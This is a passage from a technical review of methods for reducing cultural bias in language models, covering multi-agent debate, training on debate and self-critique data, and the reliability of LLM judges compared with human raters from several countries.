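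GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may keep to a role better. Tan and colleagues also avoid the first-speaker problem by having all five personas answer at once. But they explicitly ask for conformity in their second prompt. They call the strategy "Seeking Common Ground while Reserving Differences", after a Chinese diplomatic phrase, yet the instruction refers only to common ground, agreement and "a general answer".

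### Blandness and cost

The instruction also explains the breakfast answer, a carbohydrate with something tasty and a hot drink. That describes breakfast in much of the world but is no use to a person who wants to know what to cook. Qwen3-8B's version was neutral but still informative. It included bread, eggs and porridge, with tea or coffee, and the caveat that breakfast varies by region. The vote measures only whether an answer leans towards a culture, so it can't show which of the two is more helpful.

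Tan and colleagues counted distinct content words per 100 characters to show that cultural debate keeps its answers informative. Cultural debate scored 8.65, direct answers 8.11 and ordinary debate 4.29. This measure favours short texts, which have less room for repetition, and it counts a vague phrase like "staple carbohydrate" the same as a specific one like "boiled eggs". A better test would use questions with right answers, such as those about the NormAd stories. Accuracy should fall if the method makes a model vaguer, but nobody has tried this. The researchers say that neutrality may not suit every task or user.

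Each answer takes eleven calls to the model, five in each of the two rounds and one for the summary, and the second-round prompts are longer because they contain the other personas' answers. Ki and colleagues' method takes six calls, plus one to the judge if the models disagree, and they measured a running time about six times that of a single answer. That much computation may be acceptable for a guide that thousands of people will read, but it is a lot for a casual question about breakfast.

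A method that uses fewer model calls might work as well as debate. For the stronger models in Anantaprayoon and colleagues' experiments, one sentence asking for an unbiased answer achieved much of what a critic did. Tan and colleagues compared their method with a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning and ordinary debate, but not with a prompt that simply asks for examples from several regions. Without that comparison, it isn't clear that the debate improves answers enough to justify ten extra calls. A developer could also run the debates once and train a model on the results to answer in a single call.

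## Training a model on the output of debates and critiques

A developer who trains a model on the output of a debate or critique pipeline pays for the extra model calls only once, while collecting the data:

1. A model answers a set of prompts, with or without a cultural role.
2. Models debate or criticise the answers, and may revise them.
3. A labelling model or a fixed rule decides which versions are better and discards unclear cases.
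4. The developer fine-tunes a model on the better versions, runs DPO on pairs of better and worse ones, or uses the pairs to train a reward model for RLHF.

Tan and colleagues' cultural debate takes eleven model calls per answer, so 5,000 debates would take 55,000 calls. A model trained on the results needs one call per answer, which saves ten calls each time. It would therefore save as many calls as the debates used after 5,500 answers, not counting the compute used for training.

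### Scoring what the debaters say

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces an early example, RLDF, in which debates are meant to expose bias rather than settle on an answer. For each kind of bias, a model invents 2,000 topics and plays three debaters from different groups for five rounds. In debates about age, for instance, people of 20, 40 and 60 discuss gardening. The model then acts as referee and scores each statement for bias from 0 to 10. Statements above 3 count as high-bias and the rest as low-bias. The low-bias statements become examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and pairs of high- and low-bias statements train a reward model for reinforcement learning with PPO. The model in training plays every part in self-reflection mode, while a stronger model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo does so in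 teacher-student mode.

The debates covered age, nationality, institution, beauty and profession. The table shows accuracy on BBQ in teacher-student mode.

| Model | All: untrained | All: SFT | All: RLDF | Nationality: untrained | Nationality: SFT | Nationality: RLDF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 44.2% | 62.9% | 63.4% | 51.1% | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 60.7% | 62.8% | 48.6% | 59.1% | 61.7% |
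| ChatGLM3 6B | 37.7% | 57.6% | 59.3% | 44.1% | 54.9% | 57.1% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 42.4% | 61.5% | 62.9% | 49.2% | 61.4% | 62.9% |

Ordinary SFT achieved more than nine-tenths of RLDF's overall improvement for every model, so the reward model and the reinforcement learning added little.

The results of a second test, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the models' answers for bias from 0 to 100, are hard to rely on. In teacher-student mode, the nationality score fell by exactly 6.83 points for three of the four models. In self-reflection mode, all four nationality scores match, to two decimal places, scores the paper reports for other conditions. The Qwen and Llama 2 scores match those of the untrained models, the ChatGLM3 score matches the one for a prompt to think step by step, and the Baichuan2 score matches the one for a rival training method. This test therefore provides no dependable nationality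 result for self-reflection mode.

### Conversations built around survey answers

In RLDF, a model decides which statements are biased, whereas *CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) relies on surveys. Three of its researchers had worked on CultureLLM, which only reworded survey questions, and wanted more varied training data. They took 4,100 survey items from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn them into 41,000 conversations. In each one, Lily, an English speaker, discusses the question with someone from another culture, such as an Arab called Abdul. The prompt includes the survey answer for Abdul's culture and tells the agents to keep to it. Without this instruction, Abdul's opinions contradicted those of Arab respondents.

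GPT-4 then extracts the opinions about Abdul's culture, drops irrelevant ones and rewrites any that contradict the survey. A clustering step removes near-duplicates. Abdul's positions therefore come from the survey, while the reasons and related customs come from the conversation. For example, the conversation turns the survey answer that people want to make their parents proud into the claim that Arabs equate their parents' happiness with their own success. No survey respondent gave that reason, so it may be plausible but invented.

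The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo separately for eight cultures and tested it mainly on recognising offensive text, hate speech, spam and similar content. The fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 in five of the eight cultures. The researchers tested each step in four cultures, using F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Portuguese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
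| None (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.370 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.593 |
| Opinions from the conversations | 0.451 | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.594 |
| After GPT-4's check | 0.486 | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.604 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 0.514 | 0.644 | 0.692 | 0.603 |

The Chinese model gained 24 points, while the Portuguese model gained only one. But half of the Chinese test is spam detection, which has little to do with Chinese values, and a fifth of the Korean test items are English posts from Reddit. As with CultureLLM, some of the improvement may come from models learning to give clear verdicts.

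The best evidence that the conversations themselves help comes from a comparison with training data made without them. Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to list ten reasons for each survey answer and trained models on the lists. On the Chinese, Korean and Turkish tests, models trained on GPT-3.5's conversations did better than models trained on lists from either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

They also had 24 people aged 22 to 25 learn about a culture by talking to either a fine-tuned model or GPT-4, then answer a questionnaire on that culture's values. People who used the fine-tuned models came closer to the reference answers, with an average distance of 176, compared with 216 for those who used GPT-4. However, only two people used each model for each culture, and their study outline covered much the same subjects as the questionnaire, including whether it is bad to have two bosses. Many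 participants found GPT-4 vague, which suggests that the fine-tuned models did better partly because they gave more definite opinions.

### Training on a model's own answers

A model can also produce training data without a survey or a teacher. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) describes CultureSPA, in which Llama 3 8B wrote about 13,000 questions modelled on the WVS. The model answered each question with no cultural role and then as a person from each of 18 countries. Whenever the role changed the answer, the researchers kept the new answer as a training example, which gave them 62,127 examples, or about 27% of the answers given in a role. In a second version, they first prompted the model to compare the culture with three similar and three different ones. For Nigeria, the similar cultures were those of Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Kenya.

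The table shows alignment scores, where 100 means the model always gives a country's most common WVS answer. The "short prompt" only assigns the role, and the "long prompt" adds the comparison.

| Training and test prompt | 18-country average | United States | China | Nigeria | Ethiopia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, short prompt | 66.2 | 70.3 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| Untrained, long prompt | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
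| Trained on short-prompt answers, short prompt | 67.3 | 72.5 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 60.5 |
| Trained on long-prompt answers, short prompt | 68.0 | 71.5 | 67.4 | 65.4 | 64.4 |

The last row shows that training can replace a longer prompt. The model trained on long-prompt answers did slightly better with the short prompt than the untrained model did with the long one. But training on short-prompt answers raised the average by only 1.1 points, less than switching to the long prompt did, and lowered the scores of four countries, Ethiopia's the most.

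Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, started with a teacher and then let the model produce its own examples. Their target is a stereotype that enters early in a model's reasoning and shapes the rest. When they forced models to begin with a biased step, the models wrote something like "wait" or "but" in 12% to 33% of cases, yet usually still reached the biased conclusion. Training Qwen3-8B to correct itself took three stages:

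1. GPT-4o writes fair reasoning for 10,000 BBQ questions, and the untrained Qwen supplies biased answers. Qwen learns to write the fair answer both from scratch and after seeing a biased answer with an instruction to correct it.
2. Qwen trains on pairs of answers that share a beginning and then split into a fair and a biased continuation. The method resembles DPO but compares only the continuations, so it doesn't penalise sound reasoning before the split.
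3. Qwen answers 5,000 questions without labels and revises each answer three times. If the last three versions reach the same conclusion, the final version becomes the preferred answer and the first the rejected one. The researchers run this stage twice.

The second and third stages also include a term that discourages the model from improving only on easy questions. It uses Jain's fairness index,

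$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_j r_j\right)^2}{B\sum_j r_j^2}$$

where B is the number of pairs in a batch and r_j is how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer in pair j. For two pairs that have each moved by 1, J is 1. If one has moved by 2 and the other not at all, J is 0.5, even though the average movement is the same.

Across the study's six bias tests, Qwen averaged 74.8 before training, 77.6 after the first stage, 77.7 after the second and 78.8 after the third. Most of the improvement came with GPT-4o's examples, and Qwen's own revisions added about one point.

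The bad drafts were an important part of the data. Feng and colleagues trained one version only to write the fair answers from scratch. Its average score over all eight tests, including science and mathematics, fell from 78.3 to 44.2 when they asked it to correct itself. The average for the version also trained to correct biased answers rose from 80.6 to 80.9. A developer who trains a model only on a pipeline's final answers could produce one that gives better first answers but makes them worse when a user asks it to check them.

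The researchers report the same success with Llama 3.1 8B, but this is weak evidence that the method works on other models. After the first stage, Llama's scores are identical to Qwen's on seven of the eight tests, and two different models would be very unlikely to match that often.

### How labelling errors reach the trained model

Suppose a labelling model prefers the wrong answer in 10% of pairs. If the mistakes are random, every subject has about nine right labels for each wrong one, and a model trained on them will usually learn the right preference. But a blind spot concentrates the mistakes on one subject. If they are all about Ethiopian weddings, which make up 10% of the pairs, the trained model will learn the wrong preference on that subject. The labels are equally accurate overall in both cases, but collecting more pairs from the same labeller would help only in the first.

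The rules that CultureSPA and Self-Debias use to select examples can't detect such errors. CultureSPA keeps answers that change when the model takes on a cultural role, but a changed answer may be a stereotype. Self-Debias keeps answers that stop changing during revision, but a model can settle on a mistake. Xu and colleagues found that stable answers can be more biased. When they trained a model on answers that stayed the same in a cultural role, its alignment improved only for countries such as Canada, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, and fell markedly for Asian and African countries. Staying the same in a cultural role is different from staying the same across revisions, but the result is a reason not to treat consistency as proof that an answer is right for a culture.

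In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether bias passes from generated data into a model. They had Llama 3.1 8B write deliberately biased text, mixed it with real survey data so that it made up 5% to 50% of the total, and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture. They studied Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures. On tasks closely tied to bias, such as detecting misogyny, even a small share of biased text reduced performance, and larger shares reduced it further. On less closely related tasks, such as detecting hate speech in general, a share of 10% or 20% usually improved performance. A developer who tested only the second kind of task could therefore miss the decline on the first.

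The harm also differed between groups. When 20% or 50% of the training text was biased, the model used more negative adjectives in stories about Arabs, while stories about Spanish characters became less negative. In a separate experiment, training on gender-biased text made the model recommend Arab candidates for jobs less often, so one kind of bias can affect another. Repeating the cycle of generation and training amplified the bias until it harmed the majority groups too.

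Because the researchers asked for biased text, these results probably overstate how much bias a careful pipeline would pass on. The study also covers only SFT on a model's own output and leaves preference training and data from other models to future work, so nobody has measured how far a teacher model's cultural blind spots carry over through a method like RLDF.

A blind spot is harder to notice if the model that labels the data also grades the result, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in RLDF's second test. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B and had those three models judge the results. GPT-4o and Gemini each clearly favoured the models trained on their own answers, but GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no such favouritism when compared with each other. RLDF's BBQ results are less exposed to this problem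 because BBQ has an answer key.

### Checks on the data and tests on new cultures

| Method | Source of the labels | Outside evidence behind the labels | People involved in testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLDF | the model itself or a teacher | none | five computer science students scored answers |
| CulturePark | GPT-3.5 Turbo, checked by GPT-4 | survey answers | 24 learners used the models |
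| CultureSPA | the model itself | none | none |
| Self-Debias | GPT-4o, then the model itself | BBQ questions, in the first two stages | none |

CulturePark has the strongest safeguard, because survey answers limit what the agents can claim. None of the four studies reports that native speakers checked the training data. In the RLDF study, five students gave the teacher-trained models nationality bias scores within three points of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but such a small group from one course is a poor test of whether an answer suits other cultures. CultureSPA and Self-Debias tested the trained models against human survey answers or existing benchmarks, which can reveal a bad result but doesn't correct the labels that caused it.

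None of the studies tested whether the gains extend to cultures absent from the debates or the training data. CultureSPA trained on all 18 countries it tested, and CulturePark tested each model on its own culture. Self-Debias used several benchmarks outside its training data but reported no results by culture. RLDF comes closest, since BBQ includes race, gender and disability, which were not among RLDF's five debate subjects. RLDF raised Qwen's accuracy on race from 52.9% to 76.3%, but ordinary SFT reached 74.7%, so the model may mainly have learned a better way to answer this kind of question.

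It is feasible to test whether cultural training transfers to cultures left out of the training data. *Zhyper* (2025), which adapts a model to a culture without using debates, trains on some countries and regions and tests on others. A version that gave each culture a fixed code did better on the cultures in its training data but failed on new ones. A version that used text descriptions transferred to new countries, though less well to Oceania, perhaps because Oceania differed more from the regions in the training data.

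## How far the models that judge bias can be trusted

The evidence that cultural debate reduces bias depends on the judgement of other language models, which decided what counted as biased in that study. Unlike a multiple-choice test such as BBQ, a story, an interview or a sentence about breakfast has no answer key. Paying people to read thousands of such texts is slow and expensive, so researchers usually use a judge model. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites early work in which GPT-4 matched human judgement more than 80% of the time in English. It also reports that judge models tend to favour longer answers and their own answers, and that their verdicts can change with the order of the answers. Of 650 papers that mention judge models, only 33 dealt with several languages or with languages that have little text online, and most of those relied on a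 single judge.

Wan and colleagues asked the judge model for a yes-or-no answer on whether the interviewer's language suggests someone from outside the interviewee's culture. Tan and colleagues asked for one of six labels: no bias, Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern or other. Neither question is about whether the text is accurate or useful. The answers also depend heavily on what a judge counts as culturally specific, since "eggs, toast, or cereal" could be seen as a Western breakfast or just as breakfast.

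### Eight judges and one set of answers

Tan and colleagues had eight models judge the same answers separately. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's English answers that each judge labelled unbiased.

| Judge | Direct answer | Ordinary debate | Cultural debate | Change from direct to cultural debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 53.0 | 93.9 | +33.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.0 | 59.0 | 77.0 | +26.0 |
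| GPT-5 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 88.0 | +15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0 | 20.0 | 54.0 | +13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 | +1.0 |
| Mistral Large | 17.0 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 0 |
| GLM4 9B | 99.0 | 96.0 | 99.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | −9.0 |
| Average | 47.6 | 39.5 | 57.6 | +10.0 |

The share of direct answers labelled unbiased ranged from 10% to 99% across the eight judges, although they all rated the same answers. Cultural debate raised the average share by ten points, but for four of the judges the share rose by no more than one point, and for one of those four it fell. GLM4's share was already too high to rise. Llama's and Mistral's shares could have risen substantially, but both judges still labelled at least 80% of the debated answers Western. If the eight judges are treated as a sample of possible judges, the average gain has a standard error of about 5 points and a 95%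 confidence interval from roughly −2 to 22.

GPT-4o seems to favour the kind of answer that cultural debate produces, whichever model writes it. The largest rise came when it judged its own text, which is consistent with self-preference, but it also recorded rises of 38 points for Mistral Large's answers and 24 for Qwen3-8B's.

The judges also disagreed about which culture an answer leaned towards. GPT-4o labelled 38% of its own direct answers in Chinese as East Asian and 8% as Western, while Mistral Large labelled 23% of the same answers as East Asian and 54% as Western. Every judge except GLM4 found fewer Western answers in Chinese than in English, so the language of the prompt probably affects which culture the answers lean towards. But only three of the eight judges found more East Asian answers than Western ones in Chinese.

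### A vote among copies of one judge

Tan and colleagues settle this disagreement by a vote among copies of GPT-4o with cultural personas. The most common label wins, and ties count as "no bias". They call this tie-break a conservative default, but it favors a method meant to remove bias.

The rule can also return "no bias" when most of the judges found bias. If two of five judges choose "no bias" and the other three choose Western, East Asian and Middle Eastern, "no bias" wins. If each judge independently chose "no bias" 40% of the time, Western 30% and East Asian 30%, five judges would label about 58% of answers unbiased. If the other 60% of labels were all Western, the figure would be about 32%. The rule therefore matters most in Chinese, where the labels for bias are split between two cultures. GPT-4o's direct Chinese answers scored 53% with GPT-4o as the only judge and 77% by vote, while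 its English ones scored 60% and 69%. The personas may account for some of that difference.

Of the eight separate judges, GPT-4o recorded the largest English gain for each of the three models tested. A vote among copies of GPT-4o can average out random mistakes, but not a preference they all share. The judges' personas also resemble the debaters', so the test is close to what the method was meant to achieve.

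Ordinary debate did worse than a direct answer in all six cases (three models in two languages) when judged by vote, but better in three of them by the average of the eight separate judges. For Mistral Large in English, debate lowered the score from 62% to 40% by vote but raised it from 43.9% to 46.0% by average. The claim that ordinary debate makes answers more biased is therefore much less certain than the vote suggests.

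Using different models as voters, like using different models as critics, would help only if they made different mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test built on riddles from many communities, the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found particularly weak agreement between judges on cultural sensitivity, and warns that a jury of models can add variability without becoming more reliable.

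### How much of the gain could be chance

Each of Tan and colleagues' percentages comes from a single run on 100 questions. If the unbiased shares under two methods are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{100}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{100}}$$

With voting, GPT-4o's English score rose from 69% to 86%. This 17-point gain is about three times its standard error of 5.8 points, so chance would rarely produce it. Its Chinese score rose from 77% to 83%, a gain of 6 points with a standard error of 5.6. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear nearly three times in ten. The average Chinese gain across all three models is 5.7 points with a standard error of about 3.6, which is still inconclusive.

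The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both methods answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably give a more precise result. No calculation of this kind accounts for the choice of judge, which changed the score for GPT-4o's direct English answers by 89 points.

### Choosing a judge by its agreement with people

Tan and colleagues report no comparison between their judges and human raters. Wan and colleagues did make one before choosing a judge for their interview scripts. Two college students who were familiar with cultural studies labelled 100 scripts, and the researchers measured agreement with kappa,

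$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is how often the raters agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. The correction matters when one label is very common. If a judge and a person each call 90% of answers unbiased at random, they will agree 82% of the time, but kappa will be 0.

Agreement between the two students was 0.60. With o4-mini as a third rater, agreement among all three was 0.53. When each of the six other candidates took o4-mini's place, it was 0.38 for GPT-5 mini, 0.28 for GPT-4.1 mini, and between −0.16 and 0.14 for the other four. The 0.53 includes the agreement between the two students, so o4-mini's agreement with a student was probably nearer 0.5. It may be slightly lower on new scripts, because Wan and colleagues picked the best of seven judges on the same 100 scripts they used to report its agreement.

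Random mistakes by o4-mini can't explain the large gap that Wan and colleagues found between American scripts and the others, because they would pull every country's share of outsider scripts towards 50% and shrink the gap. Only mistakes that depend on the country could create a gap, such as labelling every script about Papua New Guinea as an outsider's. The check of the judge's labels covered ten scripts per country, too few to rule this out. GPT-4o wrote all of them, but the judge later labelled scripts by four other models too.

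### Judges and raters from several countries

Several 2026 studies compared judge models with raters from more than one culture. For *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) recruited 60 people, five from each of 12 countries. Each person read 31 short scenes and decided whether an AI system had shown a given behaviour fully, partially or not at all. The six behaviours included political bias and implicit stereotyping. The best of four judges, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with the majority of raters at a kappa of 0.63, calculated so that a disagreement counts less when one of the two ratings is "partially".

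People from the same country often disagreed. On the same measure, agreement was 0.54 in Nigeria, 0.52 in Egypt, 0.36 in the United States, 0.15 in the United Kingdom, 0.13 in India and 0.10 in France. The judges did best in the countries whose raters agreed most, so a low score for France may reflect divided raters more than a poor judge. A judge's score of 0.63 also doesn't show that it is better than a person, because it is compared with the majority of five raters, which is steadier than any one of them.

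Raters in Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines were stricter about stereotypes than those elsewhere. On four of the eleven issues the scenes covered, the majority in one country said yes and the majority in another said no. The judge models' labels varied less between countries than the raters' did. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote different scenes for each country, so some of the variation between raters may come from the scenes.

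*JuICE* (2026) sets a harder task. Judges must find the cultural and linguistic errors that 44 native speakers marked in 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Each judge receives an F1 score, which combines the share of its objections that are justified with the share of errors it finds. The best judge overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.51, where 1 is perfect. The table gives results by country and language.

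| Judge | US, English | Korea, Korean | Korea, English | Indonesia, Indonesian | Indonesia, English | Bangladesh, Bengali | Bangladesh, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| EXAONE 4.5 33B | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

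The Bengali texts contain many plain language mistakes, which are easier to find, while half of the errors in the American texts are subtler, so the results don't show that the leading models understand Bangladesh better than the United States. EXAONE, which specialises in Korean, did much worse than the general models even in Korean, so a regional model isn't automatically a better judge of its region.

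Subtler errors matter most for cultural bias. One Indonesian example presents the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, though many Indonesian readers associate it with death and spirits. The six best judge models found 38% to 69% of factual errors about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of cases of missing essential context. Native speakers upheld 84% to 93% of the errors that two judge models flagged while the researchers were building the test, compared with 64% to 87% of those that another native speaker flagged. The errors a judge model flags are therefore usually worth taking seriously, but its failure to flag any is weak evidence that a text is free of cultural errors.

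When the instructions included definitions and examples of each kind of error, the share of errors that Gemma 4 31B found rose only slightly, from 34% to 39%, but the share of its objections that were justified fell from 60% to 52%.

Other studies report closer agreement. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found that three judges agreed with human labels on cultural questions at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.77. The sample covered South Korea, Japan, Spain, the United States and Germany, all rich countries with plenty of text online. *CURE* (2025) found correlations of 0.72 to 0.81 between its judge and three trained annotators. Of the 78 cases where they disagreed most, 38% involved differences between groups within a culture and 32% involved unstated cultural priorities.

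Judges also do fairly well when they can check an answer against a reference, though they can apply it too strictly. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges agreed with annotators about 86% of the time on whether answers fitted a documented norm. When they disagreed, the judge was stricter about 86% of the time. On *CulturalRiddles*, individual judges agreed with people at a kappa of about 0.8, but they rejected 25% to 29% of valid alternative answers and only about 5% of the standard ones. Such a judge could penalise a model for naming a real wedding dish that isn't on the list. Agreement varied by community, from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan.

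The evidence on less widely used languages is mixed. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models in 25 languages and found that their verdicts were inconsistent across languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3. Consistency was worst in languages with little text online, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. In *M-GATE* (2026), the average score from three model judges correlated at 0.78 with the average from three people, and the match was no worse in languages with little text online. But M-GATE tests grammar and translation, and accurate scores on those don't show that a model can judge cultural norms, such as what is polite in Kenya.

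### What a sound test needs

A sound test would have native raters label at least a sample of the answers without knowing which method produced them. This need not be very expensive. Ayad and colleagues paid $3,022.50 for the 1,860 labels in their main round, or about $1.60 each. At that price, five raters from each of five regions could each label 100 direct answers and 100 debated ones for about $8,000 in total.

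The researchers should report results for each culture and how much its raters agreed, because a majority label hides disagreement. They also need more questions and repeated runs. A study would need about 700 questions for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 77% to 83%, or fewer if it compared the methods question by question. Running the same 100 questions again would show how much a model's answers vary by chance, but not whether the result holds for other questions.

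Finally, the raters should judge whether each answer would help the person who asked, because an answer can be unbiased but too vague to be useful. For example, "People usually eat food" would count as an unbiased answer to a question about breakfast.
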